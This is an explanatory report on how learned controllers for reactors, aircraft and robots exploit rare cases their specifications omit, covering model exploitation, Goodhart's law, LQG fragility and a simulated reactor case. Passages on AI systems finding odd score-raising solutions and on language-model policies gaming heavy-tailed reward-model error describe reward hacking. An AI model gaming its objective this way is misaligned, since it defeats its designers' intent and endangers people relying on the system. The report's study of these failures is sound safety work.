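# How learned controllers in safety-critical systems exploit the rare cases their specifications leave out

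## Learned controllers, their specifications and what those leave out

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into actions on that system, such as the rule a thermostat or an autopilot follows. Engineers traditionally wrote these rules by hand or derived them from equations. A computer finds a learned controller by search, trying out actions or candidate rules, scoring the results against a description of the task, and keeping what scores well. Researchers have built learned controllers for drones, robot hands, chemical reactors and many other systems.

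The specification, which describes the controller's task, always leaves something out. Engineers omit effects they judge too rare or too small to matter, which is usually sound when they design the controller by hand. But if the specification for a learned controller mistakenly gives a high score for entering one of the omitted cases, the search will tend to find controllers that enter it, and an effect that was rare under the old controller becomes common under the new one. The consequences are worst in safety-critical systems, where a wrong action can injure people or destroy equipment.

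### A reactor and its controller

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes a simulated polymerisation reactor, a stirred tank of one cubic metre in which small molecules (the monomer) link into long chains (the polymer) and give off heat. The controller's two actions are setting the feed rate of the initiator, the chemical that starts new chains, between 0 and 2.5 kilograms an hour, and setting the temperature of the cooling jacket between 300 and 350 kelvin (roughly 27 to 77 °C). It receives noisy measurements of the monomer and polymer concentrations and the outlet temperature. It gets no measurement of the initiator in the tank or of the radicals that carry the reaction along.

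Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant and the controller form a closed loop, in which each affects the other over time. The feed rate changes the temperature, which changes the next measurement, which changes the next feed rate. So a controller partly determines which situations it will face. If it lets the tank heat up, it then has to control a hot tank. An image classifier doesn't have this effect on its inputs, since mislabeling one photograph does not change the next.

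Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop in three lines:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the full state of the plant at time step $k$, $u_k$ the action, $w_k$ a disturbance such as an impurity in the feed, $y_k$ the measurements and $v_k$ the noise in them. The function $f$ describes how the plant moves from one state to the next. The function $\pi$ is the controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy.

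### From a reward to a controller

To learn $\pi$, a computer needs a number, called the reward, that measures how well things are going. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) gives a typical reward for a related reactor, where the aim is to make the most product in the shortest time. The reward subtracts a large penalty whenever the process breaks a constraint. It also subtracts a penalty for large jumps in the control inputs, because operators usually prefer smooth control that reduces wear on the actuators (the valves and pumps that carry out the commands).

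Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The computer starts with a poor policy, applies its actions, records the states and rewards that follow, adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions which led to high reward become more likely, and repeats this a great many times. Formally it looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\right]$$

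the expected sum of the rewards $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on at successive time steps, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The subscript on the expectation is easy to pass over, but much depends on it: the average runs over the states that this particular policy brings about.

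Engineers usually run those trials in a simulator, a program that computes an approximation of $f$, rather than on a real reactor. The reinforcement-learning methods best suited to control need extremely large amounts of data, according to Schoellig and colleagues, and they don't guarantee safety. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) gives the same two reasons for simulation, the number of trials and the danger of exploring. It adds that the simulated dynamics differ from the real ones, so a controller that works in simulation may fail outside it.

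The computer can also learn the model itself. It uses logged data to fit a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It can then either train a policy on extra practice data generated by the model or use the model to plan while the plant is running. When planning, it uses the model at each step to compare possible sequences of actions, picks the sequence with the best predicted score, carries out the first action, and then plans again.

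These routes differ in cost and speed, but the score in each comes at least partly from a model. This is true even of "model-free" methods, which build no model of their own. If their trials ran in a simulator, the simulator's errors affected the result.

### What a specification contains

In this report, a specification has four parts: an objective, a model of the plant, safety requirements and stated operating conditions. Each part leaves things out in a different way. The parts correspond closely to the objective function, dynamics, constraints and disturbances in the formulation of Schoellig and colleagues, who add that in practice engineers may know the first three only partially or not at all.

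*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a stirred-tank reactor controller that maps two temperatures to a valve opening. The reward includes a weighting factor, $(e^{\alpha t/T}-1)/(e^{\alpha}-1)$ with $\alpha = 5$, that rises over the course of a run so that the settled stage at the end counts for more than the start. Halfway through the run, the factor is about 0.08. This is a sensible choice for a plant that mostly runs in steady operation, but it means the early minutes hardly affect the term that the factor multiplies.

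The plant model leaves out some physics. The usual equations for a stirred tank assume that its contents are perfectly mixed and all at one temperature, but a real tank of thickening polymer can have hot spots. Some polymerisations also show a "gel effect". Once enough polymer has built up, the liquid becomes so viscous that growing chains terminate more slowly than normal, and the reaction speeds up sharply. An engineer whose plant always runs at low polymer concentration might reasonably leave this effect out of the model.

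Safety requirements can be exact and still incomplete. El Mabsout writes one for an oven in temporal logic, a formal language for describing behaviour over time: whenever the temperature exceeds 400 °F, it must drop below 400 °F within one second and stay there for at least ten seconds. The formula limits how long the oven stays above 400 °F but not how hot it gets. This is harmless for an oven, since no oven heats and cools that fast. But a requirement of the same form for pressure or electric current, which can spike, would permit brief spikes of any size.

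The simulated polymerisation reactor lets its controller request a jacket temperature of 300 kelvin at any time. A real plant without refrigeration could not reach that temperature on a day when its cooling water arrives at 305 kelvin. If the stated operating conditions do not mention hot days, a policy that relies on maximum cooling at the last moment looks safe.

Safety engineers had noticed the problem by 2018, when a thread on their mailing list turned to a database of odd solutions that AI systems had found. Dariusz Walter observed that the solutions exposed gaps in the descriptions of the environment and in the cost functions, and that none of the systems seemed to have broken a stated rule. He suggested that a simulator would have to be as rigorous as the safety requirements. In the same thread, Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, passed on the terms that DeepMind researchers use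 for the discrepancy. The "ideal" specification is what the designers wanted, and the "revealed" specification is the one implied by the system's behaviour. He added, rightly, that the problem is older than machine learning, which only provides new ways to run into it.

### The specification tail and optimisation pressure

A specification's tail is the set of rare states and effects that it omits or describes badly, named after the thin ends of a probability distribution. In the reactor, the gel effect belongs to the tail as long as the plant seldom reaches a high polymer concentration. How often it does depends on the controller, so a cautious operator and an aggressive one can run the same tank and have quite different tails. A controller's visit frequency, which researchers also call occupancy, is how often it brings the plant into a given state and takes a given action there.

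Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or planning selects for a high score under the specification. Training a large neural network over millions of simulated steps applies far more of it than tuning a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback rule, because the PID controller's three adjustable numbers allow only a narrow range of behaviour. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* takes an intermediate approach, using learning to adjust the parameters of an operating recipe while conventional PID controllers hold the reactor temperature.

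Harder training does harm only when the model underestimates a danger. If the model exaggerates the danger of high polymer concentrations, harder training just keeps the reactor further from them, which somewhat reduces output. But a model that omits the gel effect predicts that a concentrated mixture will yield more product at a manageable temperature. The more thoroughly the computer optimises, the more likely it is to choose a policy that runs the tank concentrated, and in the real tank this produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it.

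"Specification tail" is not a standard term, and the literature covers the subject under several names, in fields whose researchers do not always read one another's work. Reinforcement-learning researchers use "model exploitation" for cases where a policy raises its score through an error in the model without doing better in the real system. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Writers on the law use "extremal Goodhart" for the relevant variant, in which optimisation pushes the system into a region where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. Control theorists have long written about "unmodelled dynamics", the plant behaviour that the design equations ignore. Schoellig and colleagues describe the standard response, which is to treat the model's error as a disturbance of limited size or to give it a probability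 distribution. This works as far as the limit or distribution holds in the states the new controller will visit. They also point out that a controller that learns only from a fixed set of logged data may meet states and actions that the data hardly cover, a problem known as distribution shift.

### Chance, selection and attack

A plant can meet a rare effect in three ways. Chance can bring it, as when lightning strikes, a sensor fails or a bad batch of monomer arrives. An adversary can cause it, for instance by feeding false readings to the controller. Or training can select a controller that drives the plant into the conditions where the effect occurs, as with the reactor whose model left out the gel effect. This third way, which requires no fault or malice, is the one that learned controllers add and the one at issue here.

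Discussions of machine-learning safety tend to concentrate on chance and attack. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides its chapter on robustness into unpredictable rare events and "carefully crafted and deceptive threats". One of its examples doesn't quite fit this division. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and set off a feedback loop that erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that computer systems can create rare events as well as fail because of them. Their account doesn't indicate that the trading systems had been through the kind of selection described above, but the closed loop is the same.

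If chance is the only source of the effect, an engineer can estimate the danger from how often the effect occurred in the past. With selection, past frequency no longer indicates the danger, because the record belongs to a different controller. Selection also differs from attack in timing, since an attacker has to find an opportunity, while a policy that exploits a modelling error can do so on every shift.

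### Why engineers neglect rare effects

None of this makes it foolish to leave rare effects out. A specification that covered everything would be impossible to write and useless to compute with, and engineers have good methods for deciding what they can set aside. Civil aviation has the most explicit ones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the United States regulator, revised its rules for large aeroplanes in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024 and brought them closer to the European ones. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ties the severity of a failure condition to how often it may occur:

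| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins | Probable | 10⁻³ or less (for reference only) |
| Major | Significantly reduced margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
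| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure, one in a billion per hour, comes from the safety standard that British regulators drew up for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. At that rate, if an aircraft type flies a hundred million hours over its service life, any one such condition is expected to occur 0.1 times.

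Under FAA guidance, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its probability, and a calculation that meets 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur. The guidance still lets designers leave out some cases. They generally need not consider a single failure combined with an operating or environmental condition that is itself extremely remote, and the definition of an external event excludes sabotage.

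People who reason this way assume, though they rarely say so, that the design process does not itself make the neglected effect more frequent. This is close to true for lightning, although an autopilot that chose its own route could change how often the aircraft meets a storm. The assumption can be badly wrong for states that the controller itself brings about.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the reactor's logs put the tank in the gel-effect region for one hour in a million, and that the cooling system is out of action for one hour in ten thousand. If the two are independent, they coincide in one hour in ten billion, and an engineer can defensibly ignore the combination. Suppose a learned controller, trained on a model without the gel effect, then takes the tank into that region for one hour in ten. The two now coincide in one hour in a hundred thousand, which is a hundred thousand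 times as often, although the cooling system is as reliable as before.

The FAA warns designers to check that a rare condition and a system failure are independent before multiplying their probabilities. That check would not catch the error in this example, because the two remain independent but the probability of the rare condition has changed. Under a more relevant part of the same guidance, experience with similar systems can support an assumption only with due allowance for differences in design, duty cycle and environment. Replacing the controller changes the design, and if the new controller operates the plant in a different region, it changes the duty cycle too.

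## Why optimisation can make a rare effect common

Suppose a computer has to choose among 1,000 candidate policies, using scores from a model of the plant. For 999 of them the score equals the policy's true value, and the best of these is worth 10. The model scores the remaining policy at 11, but its true value is −100, perhaps because the policy runs the reactor in the region where the model lacks the gel effect. The average absolute error over all the candidates is only 111/1,000, or 0.111, which is about one per cent of the best policy's value. Yet a computer that picks the highest score will pick the bad policy every time.

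A less thorough search does better. If the computer draws $n$ candidates at random with replacement and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects the bad policy whenever it draws that policy at least once, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$. The table assumes that the values of the 999 sound policies are evenly spaced from 0 to 10.

| Draws | Chance of choosing the bad policy | Average score of the chosen policy | Average true value of the chosen policy |
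|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.0 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10.6 | −60 |

The model is the same in every row. As the number of draws increases, the score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at nine draws and then collapses. The number of draws only roughly represents optimisation pressure, because real training adjusts a policy step by step towards higher scores. It may therefore reach the bad policy much sooner than random drawing would, or never reach it if no series of score-raising steps leads there.

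The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the model scores one policy at −100 when it is worth 11, the average error is again 0.111, but the computer picks a policy worth 10 and loses only 1.

### How visit frequency weights each error

The example treats each policy's score as given. For a controller, the score comes from a model of how the plant moves from state to state, and a short derivation shows how errors in the predicted movements add up to an error in the score.

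Reinforcement-learning researchers usually write $s$ for the state and $a$ for the action, in place of the control engineer's $x$ and $u$. Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that the real plant moves to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat P$ be the model's version of it. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards in the real plant, and $\hat V(s)$ the model's prediction of it. Assume that the policy observes the state and that the model has the rewards right. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

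$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The same equation holds in the model, with hats on $P$ and $V$. Subtract one from the other and the rewards cancel. Then add and subtract $\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\hat V(s')$ inside the bracket:

$$\hat V(s)-V(s)=\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\sum_{s'}(\hat P-P)(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(\hat V(s')-V(s')\big)\Big]$$

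The sum containing $\hat P-P$ is the error that the model makes in this one step. The other sum is the original discrepancy again, $\hat V-V$, at the state the real plant reaches next. Substituting the equation into itself over and over pushes that sum further into the future, where the discount factor shrinks it to nothing, and leaves behind a single-step error for every step on the way. Grouping these by state and action gives the identity, for a run that starts in state $s_0$:

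$$\hat V(s_0)-V(s_0)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\sum_{s'}(\hat P-P)(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')$$

Here $d(s,a)$, the visit frequency, is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ in the real plant. A visit $t$ steps ahead counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit, so the frequencies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. The inner sum measures the model's error in the expected value of what happens next. It is large when a probability in the model is badly wrong, or slightly wrong for an outcome with very high or very low value.

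Invented figures for the reactor show the effect of the weights. Suppose that each step in the gel-effect region carries a one per cent chance of a runaway, in which the reaction heats itself faster and faster, and that the model assigns this a probability of zero. Let $\hat V$ be 50 for an ordinary state and −1,000 for a runaway, under either controller. The single-step error is then $50-(0.99\times 50-0.01\times 1{,}000)=10.5$. If the old controller spends a millionth of its discounted time in the region, $d$ is 0.0001, and the model overstates that controller's value by about 0.001. If a new controller spends a tenth of its discounted time there, $d$ is 10, and the same model, with the same single-step error, overstates the new controller's value by about 104.

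Because the controller runs in a closed loop, changing its policy alters the weights well beyond the states where the new policy acts differently. The old controller's logs cannot supply the new weights. They also hide errors in a model fitted to them, because fitting penalises each error in proportion to how often the state and action appear in the log. A pair that never appears adds nothing to the fitting error, however wrong the model is about it.

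Splitting the difference the other way gives a second formula, which uses the visit frequencies inside the model and the true values $V$. An engineer can compute those frequencies before the new controller runs on the plant, and use them to see which parts of the model the controller's score depends on. Engineers can also train policies specifically to expose the model's errors.

### Average error and uniform error

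A low average error guarantees little, then, but a low maximum error guarantees a good deal. Write $V(\pi)$ and $\hat V(\pi)$ for the true and predicted values of a whole policy, and suppose that they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy the search could choose. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest predicted value and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest true value. Then

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi^*)-\varepsilon$$

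$$\hat V(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon$$

so the chosen policy is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. The step from $\hat\pi$ to $\pi^*$ holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest predicted value, and the other two hold because no prediction is off by more than $\varepsilon$. No amount of extra searching can break this bound.

In the 1,000-policy example, $\varepsilon$ has to be 111, so the bound permits a loss of 222, but the actual loss is 110. Keeping the two errors separate in the same two lines gives a tighter bound. The loss is at most the overestimate of the chosen policy plus the underestimate of the best one. Underestimates therefore matter only for the best policy, while an overestimate of any policy can matter because any policy might be chosen.

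By the identity, small errors in single steps can add up to a large error in values. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so that values lie between 0 and 100, and suppose the model's probability for any outcome, or any set of outcomes, is off by at most 0.001. Each single-step error is then at most 0.1 and the visit frequencies add up to 100, so $\varepsilon = 0.99 \times 0.1 \times 100 = 9.9$. The chosen policy's value could fall short of the best by $2\varepsilon = 19.8$, about a fifth of the whole range. This is a worst case, since real errors partly cancel. But the accuracy assumed here is already hard to achieve, because it must hold for every state and action, including those that no log contains.

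### Two ways a model fails at the extremes

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide extremal Goodhart into two cases.

In the case they call model insufficiency, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the model simplifies it in a way that works only in the region the data cover. Their machine-learning example is a low-degree polynomial, fitted where the higher-order terms happen to be small. Suppose the true value of running a plant is $10x-0.1x^4$, where $x$ is how hard the controller drives it, and the logs cover $x$ from 0 to 1. The straight line $10x$ fits those logs to within one per cent. Driving the plant moderately harder than before does increase the true value, which peaks at about 22 near $x=2.9$. At $x=5$, however, the line predicts 50 and the true value is −12.5.

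The other case is a change of regime, in which the model can be exactly right throughout the observed region but a different relationship holds beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance, which changes the link between measured wind speed and damage. In a reactor, the boundary might be the moment when the cooling valve is fully open, after which the controller can no longer add coolant to offset extra heat. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the optimisation itself may create the conditions for such a change.

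An omitted factor is easier to find in advance than a change of regime. It usually leaves a trace in the existing data, such as the one per cent misfit at $x=1$, which a more flexible model or more precise measurements might pick up. If all the data come from one side of the boundary, they contain no trace of a change of regime, so an engineer needs knowledge of the physics or an experiment that crosses the boundary to find it.

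### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

Some model error looks more like noise than like a missing term. Manheim and Garrabrant call its effect regressional Goodhart. The candidates with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favour as well as real merit, so their true values are lower than their scores. The gap is usually small, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that its size depends on the tails of the error distribution.

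They write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, that is, if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

and otherwise it is light-tailed. They then model optimisation as selection: discard every candidate whose score falls below a threshold, and keep raising the threshold.

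Two of their theorems describe the expected true value of the survivors when $V$ and $X$ are independent. If the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and the true values have a sufficiently lighter one, the survivors' expected true value falls back to the average over all candidates, so the selection achieves nothing. If the error has a tail as light as a normal distribution's and the true values have no upper limit, the survivors' expected true value grows without bound.

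The contrast is large even when the two kinds of error have the same variance. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has variance 3. With normal error, a candidate that scores 10 has an expected true value of 2.5, and one that scores 100 has an expected true value of 25. With error from Student's $t$-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, the expected true values are about 0.4 and 0.04, so a score of 100 is good evidence of a huge error but almost no evidence of a high true value.

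Kwa and colleagues wrote about language models, which developers often train on a learned reward with a penalty for straying from a reference policy. They also prove that, with heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the reference by the usual measure. These policies do this by producing an enormous score on a tiny fraction of occasions. The proof assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that the reward depends only on the final state, as when a model writes text. A reactor meets neither condition. The proof also doesn't establish whether training would find such a policy. The tails in the two language reward models they examined looked mostly light, but the errors in a model of a plant may be distributed differently.

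The assumption that error is independent of true value carries over least well. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice, and that the obvious ways of relaxing it make the result false. Suppose true values are still normally distributed, but the error is normal with variance 4 for policies whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The model then scores every excellent policy without error. Yet as the threshold rises, nearly all the policies that pass it are mediocre ones with large positive errors, and the expected true value of those that pass approaches a limit of 1. If the error had variance 4 for every policy, that expected value would grow without limit.

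In a plant, the dependence can be much worse than this. The high concentration that raises the reactor controller's predicted output also produces the heat that the model leaves out, so the error is largest for some of the most dangerous policies. With independent error, even the heavy-tailed case only leaves the engineer with an average policy. The policy worth −100 in the opening example is far below average, which requires a link between error and harm. The extremal cases are therefore the better guide to omitted physics, while the results on tails apply more naturally to noise-like errors, such as those in values estimated from a limited number of trials.

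### An older result from control theory

Control theorists encountered a related problem in the 1970s, with no learning involved. For a plant with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller minimises the expected weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. It estimates the state from noisy measurements and acts on the estimate. Engineers already knew that the simpler linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which measures the full state exactly, has guaranteed stability margins. In continuous time, an LQR loop stays stable even if the actuator is only a little more than half as strong as the model assumes, or many times stronger.

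It was natural to hope for a similar guarantee for LQG. The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, consists of three words: "There are none." The proof is a counterexample, a plant with two state variables and one actuator whose real strength is $m$ times the modelled strength. The loop becomes unstable as soon as

$$m>1+\frac{1}{df},\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

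where $q$ is the weight on deviations relative to control effort and $\sigma$ is the intensity of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. (The symbol $d$ has nothing to do with visit frequency here.) When $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, an actuator about 6 per cent stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable. When both are 100, it takes 0.7 per cent, and when both are 10,000, a hundredth of one per cent. Raising $q$ asks for tighter control from the same model, and the controller that is optimal for the stricter demand tolerates less error in the model.

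This counterexample only partly parallels the rare cases a specification leaves out, because its actuator is slightly too strong all the time. Feedback turns that small error into instability. The example still shows that a controller can be optimal for its model and very close to failure on the real plant.

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, asked what this fragility costs when the controller comes from data. They consider a plant with an unknown parameter, $N$ recorded runs, and any algorithm that turns those runs into a stabilising linear controller. Once $N$ is large enough, the expected extra cost compared with the optimal controller, for the worst plant in a small neighbourhood of the one at hand, is at least

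$$\frac{1}{4N}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H\,F^{-1}\big)$$

The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the cost rises when the engineer designs for slightly wrong parameter values. The Fisher information $F$ measures how much information each run gives about the parameters. Learning takes many runs when the cost is sensitive to a parameter that each run gives little information about.

In Lee and colleagues' version of Doyle's example, a single number $\sigma$ sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on control effort. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the sensitivity $H$ grows as $\sigma^{-3/2}$, while the information in each run and the cost of the optimal controller both level off. Reducing $\sigma$ to a hundredth of its value therefore multiplies the amount of data needed by about a thousand. A better sensor makes the controller harder to learn because it leads to a more aggressive controller. Lee and colleagues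 call the example contrived, but they point to similar sensitivity in plants that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others. They also note that the LQR guarantee holds only in continuous time. A controller that acts in discrete steps, as any computer does, has no uniform margin even when it measures the full state.

Two of their other observations apply to omissions. If the engineer fixes part of the model at a slightly wrong value, with an error of $\varepsilon$, the extra cost scales as $\varepsilon^2H$, and collecting more data does not remove it. Data from a controller that is already close to optimal may also contain no information about the parameter that matters most, so a long record from a plant that has run smoothly for years may be nearly useless for designing its next controller. An engineer can obtain the missing information by adding test signals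 to the control input during data collection.

### When model error does no harm

Most model errors are nonetheless harmless; otherwise engineers could not use models. The $2\varepsilon$ bound covers the simplest case, in which the error is small for every policy the search can reach. A bound on the error is not enough if the bound is large. In the 1,000-policy example, no error exceeds 111, but the result is still disastrous because 111 is far larger than the differences between the sound policies.

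Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents their worst case, but they warn against capping the reward to get one. A trading program with capped rewards receives the same penalty for a huge loss as for any smaller loss that reaches the cap. A reactor controller would have the same problem if its designers capped the penalty for an explosion at the penalty for a spoiled batch.

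An omission is also harmless if no policy can reach it. A state-action pair that is never visited contributes nothing to the identity, however badly the model describes it. If a mechanical stop keeps the feed valve from opening past a certain point, the model's errors beyond that point don't matter. But the identity uses visit frequencies from the real plant, where a region that looks unreachable in the model may be reachable. A simpler controller, such as a PID rule, also helps because it can reach fewer states.

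Even a reachable omission does no damage unless it changes which policy scores highest. A model that leaves out lightning overstates the value of every policy, but if it overstates them all by the same amount, the ranking is unchanged and the computer still picks the best one. A large overestimate is also harmless if the policy still scores near the bottom. If the model had scored the bad policy at 5 instead of 11, the error would still have been 105, but a computer choosing the top score would not have picked it.

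Malikopoulos (2026), in *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control*, gives conditions under which the best control for the model is exactly the best control for the plant. He uses the Hamiltonian, a function that an optimal controller minimises at every moment:

$$H(t,x,u,\lambda)=\ell(t,x,u)+\lambda^{\top}f(t,x,u)$$

In this expression $\ell$ is the cost at the present moment, $f$ is the rate at which the state changes, and $\lambda$ gives, for each state variable, the effect of a small change in that variable on the remaining cost. (This $H$ is unrelated to the sensitivity matrix of Lee and colleagues.) The plant has its own Hamiltonian, with its own $f$ and $\lambda$. If both Hamiltonians are convex in the action $u$, and their slopes with respect to $u$ agree at the action that is best for the plant, then that action is also best for the model. For the common case of a quadratic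 penalty on control effort, Malikopoulos gives a version of this result that also requires the model's state to follow the plant's. To help it do so, he adds a penalty to the model's cost for any gap between the model's state and the measured one.

This last requirement means that the model's rates of change must match the plant's all along the path, because both start in the same state, receive the same actions and pass through the same states. The model can be wrong only off that path, where the visit frequency is zero, and the conditions on slope and convexity ensure that its errors there don't cause the controller to leave the path. The reactor model without the gel effect fails the test because its best policy leads into the region where model and plant differ.

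Some of the conditions for the quadratic case may be as easy to verify as Malikopoulos says, such as whether the action affects the model and the plant in the same way. But others involve the costates in the plant's Hamiltonian, which depend on the plant's true dynamics, and the engineer doesn't know those. Malikopoulos's analysis also assumes that the plant has no random disturbances and that the controller measures its full state, so it doesn't cover the setting of Doyle's counterexample. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why rough models often work than for certifying that a particular model will.

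Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. The opening example supports them in one respect, because finding the peak at nine draws requires knowing about the bad policy, and anyone who knew about it could remove it from the list. The argument is weaker for a controller with one plant and one task. Its engineers know much of the physics, and they can raise the concentration a little at a time while comparing the temperature with the prediction. This lets them stop in time if the omitted factor grows gradually, but if the regime changes suddenly, the prediction may hold at every step until the one that crosses the boundary.

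## Documented cases of controllers exploiting their models

To show that a controller has exploited its model, researchers need both the score the model predicts and a measurement of the outcome that does not depend on the model. They can usually get both in a simulator or a laboratory, and all the cases below come from such settings. In some cases, the "real" system is also a simulation, but a better one than the model the controller relied on. The cases are good evidence of how exploitation happens, but they don't show how often it happens in vehicles, aircraft or plants in service.

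### A chemical reactor and its learned model

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed process-control case. In a simulated vessel, substances A and C react to form a liquid product, D. The controller sets the valves on three streams: a feed of mixed A, B and C; a feed of pure A; and a purge that carries A, B and C away. Its task is to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour as quickly as possible without letting the pressure reach the level that shuts the plant down.

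In 1993, N. Lawrence Ricker proposed a set of PI controllers (PID controllers without the derivative term) for this plant. Boney and colleagues ran his design with randomly chosen targets and logged about half a million six-minute time steps, or more than five years of operation. They used these logs to train a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next, to predict the plant's ten measurements one step ahead.

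They then used the network to plan 30 hours of operation, or 300 settings for each valve. Starting from the settings that Ricker's controllers would have chosen, an optimiser called Adam made 10,000 rounds of small adjustments, each aimed at bringing the predicted production, pressure and purge composition closer to their targets. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. When Boney and colleagues applied it to the simulated plant, the measurements departed a long way from the network's predictions and the pressure went over its limit. (Their main text puts the limit at 300 kilopascals, but their appendix gives a shutdown limit of 3,000 and a target of 2,850, so the lower figure has probably lost a zero.)

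The most likely explanation is that Ricker's controllers seldom moved the valves in the way the new plan did, so five years of logs contained little data on the effects of such moves. Nobody had deliberately left any physics out of this model.

The remedy was to make unfamiliar plans expensive. Boney and colleagues trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, on short stretches of the same logs, each containing five successive sets of measurements and valve settings. They added a little random noise to each stretch and trained the network to recover the original. Given a stretch $x$ from a new plan, the network's output $g(x)$ is close to $x$ if the stretch resembles the logs, and usually far from it otherwise. The planner then maximises

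$$G_{\text{reg}}=G-\alpha\sum_{\tau}\lVert g(x_\tau)-x_\tau\rVert^2$$

where $G$ is the predicted score, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty and the sum runs over all the stretches in the plan. In theory, the correction that an ideal autoencoder makes is

$$g(x)-x=\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise and $p$ is the probability density of the noisy data. The correction therefore points towards more common kinds of operation. It also vanishes midway between two similar clusters of data, where $p$ has a low point and not a peak, so a small correction does not always mean that a stretch is familiar.

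With the penalty, the plan brought the reactor to its targets in about ten hours, much faster than Ricker's controllers, and the plant stayed close to the predicted path. That is one manoeuvre on one simulated plant. Boney and colleagues also tried the penalty on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six powered joints, using two optimisers:

| Optimiser | Average score without the penalty | With the penalty |
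|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, which samples many plans and refines the best | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Adam, which follows the slope of the predicted score | Failed | 12,796 |

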